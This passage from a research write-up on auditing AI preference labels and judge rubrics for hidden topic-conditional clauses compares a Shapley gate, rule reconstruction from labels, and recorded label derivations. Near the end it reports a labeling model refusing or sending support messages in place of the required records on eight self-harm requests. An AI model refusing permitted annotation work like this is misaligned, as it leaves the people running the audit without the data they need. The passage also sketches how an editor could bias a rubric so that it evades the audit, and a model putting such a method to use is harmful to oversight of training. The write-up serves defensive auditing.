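On RAGTruth, Opus had rewritten all ten checks in response to the labels, and the combined gate froze all of them. On SummEdits, the model had often learned a phrase from the labels and put it inside a check that otherwise matched the original draft. Freezing whole checks only partly protected this wording, and the gate recovered about half the loss. Topic-conditional clauses are also often a single sentence or exception inside a longer criterion, so a team would probably have to track the origin of each sentence to protect them.

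The Shapley gate also favors whatever is already in the rubric. It would block adding check C from the example above, because the check carries blame. If check C were already in the rubric, the gate would block its deletion, because it catches something no other check does. A team would have to narrow the clause to keep the good effect without the bad one.

The samples are small, with 24 to 36 correct reports in each comparison on the simulated systems, and all the judges and reviewers were Claude models. The study concerns unintended drift, whereas an editor who wanted to bias a rubric and could see the labeled outputs might write a check that assigns no blame on any of those outputs.

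### Reconstructing rules from the labels

A reviewer who has only the finished labels can try to infer the rules behind them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does this in five steps. A language model is given one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain the label. The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each principle to the comparisons and records which response the principle favors, or that the principle isn't relevant. Finally, the method keeps the principles that best predict the labels.

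In principle, this method could recover a sentence such as "prefer the answer that refers the user to a pharmacist". In a test that comes close to a topic-conditional clause, Findeis and colleagues created 30 comparisons from three arbitrary rules, including a preference for lemon over raspberry ice cream. The recovered principles often closely matched the originals, but each rule covered ten of the comparisons. By default, the method discards any principle that is relevant to less than 10% of the data. It would therefore drop a clause about medicines if medicines made up 2% of the labels.

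Lowering that limit creates other problems. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested a refined version that has a minimum of 2% to 4% and uses samples of at most 100 comparisons to estimate how often a principle applies. If 2% of comparisons concern medicines, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none.

The reconstructed principles are also only a rough account of the labels. A language model applying them correctly predicted 64.5% of held-out labels with the original method and 65.5% with the refined one, compared with 50% for random guessing. With the original method, that model agreed with a simple majority vote of the same principles on only 73.4% of comparisons. Different models disagreed about whether a principle applied in about 17% of cases. When they agreed that it applied, they disagreed about which response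 it favored about 28% of the time.

Clifford and colleagues point out that a flat list of principles doesn't specify when each one applies or which takes priority. A topic-conditional clause depends on that information. The method might return "prefer referrals to professionals" without the condition about medicines, which would make a narrow clause look like a weak general preference.

A reviewer could avoid some of these problems by running the method only on labels that changed between two rubrics. A clause that caused most of the changes would then be relevant to most of that data. This would work best as a follow-up to the relabeling test, when the reviewer knows that labels have shifted but not why. Neither study tried this approach, and neither tested whether the method can recover a hidden topic-conditional clause.

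### Recording the rule behind each label

A labeling system can also store the reason for each label when it creates the label. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes such a system. A language model first records the topic of the request and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the request seeks a specific method and whether the response refuses. Eight written rules turn these attributes into a verdict on each response, such as "justified refusal". A fixed ranking of verdicts then decides which response is better.

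The system stores the attributes, the rule and the verdicts with every label. Lyu and Rahmani used these records to recompute all 465 labels in their training set without calling the model again. Such records are stronger evidence than a judge's explanation because the recorded rule produced the verdict, whereas a judge can cite a clause that had no effect.

With such records, a reviewer could list every label that depends on a topic-conditional rule, then change the rule, recompute the labels and see which ones differ. The judge would not run again, so random variation in its output would not affect the comparison. Lyu and Rahmani did not try this or test whether their records would reveal a biased clause.

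The record of which rules applied can be incomplete. One of the eight rules applies only to self-harm and covers refusals that offer help. When a more general rule about refusals also applies to the response, the system records only the general rule. A reviewer who counted labels under the self-harm rule would therefore underestimate how often that rule's condition held.

The records are also useful only if the attributes in them are accurate. People labeled a test set of 200 requests, and the model's topic matched theirs in 147 of 187 usable cases (78.6%). This probably understates the model's accuracy, because most of the mismatches involved categories that the people's labels didn't include. The model also wrongly classified 43 requests as seeking step-by-step instructions, but it never missed a request that did seek them.

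In eight cases the model responded with a refusal or a message of support instead of a valid record. All eight were among the 22 requests marked as harmful and about self-harm. A relabeling test that uses a model to sort comparisons by topic could lose sensitive requests in the same way. The reviewer should sort those requests by hand, since a clause about self-harm may affect them most.
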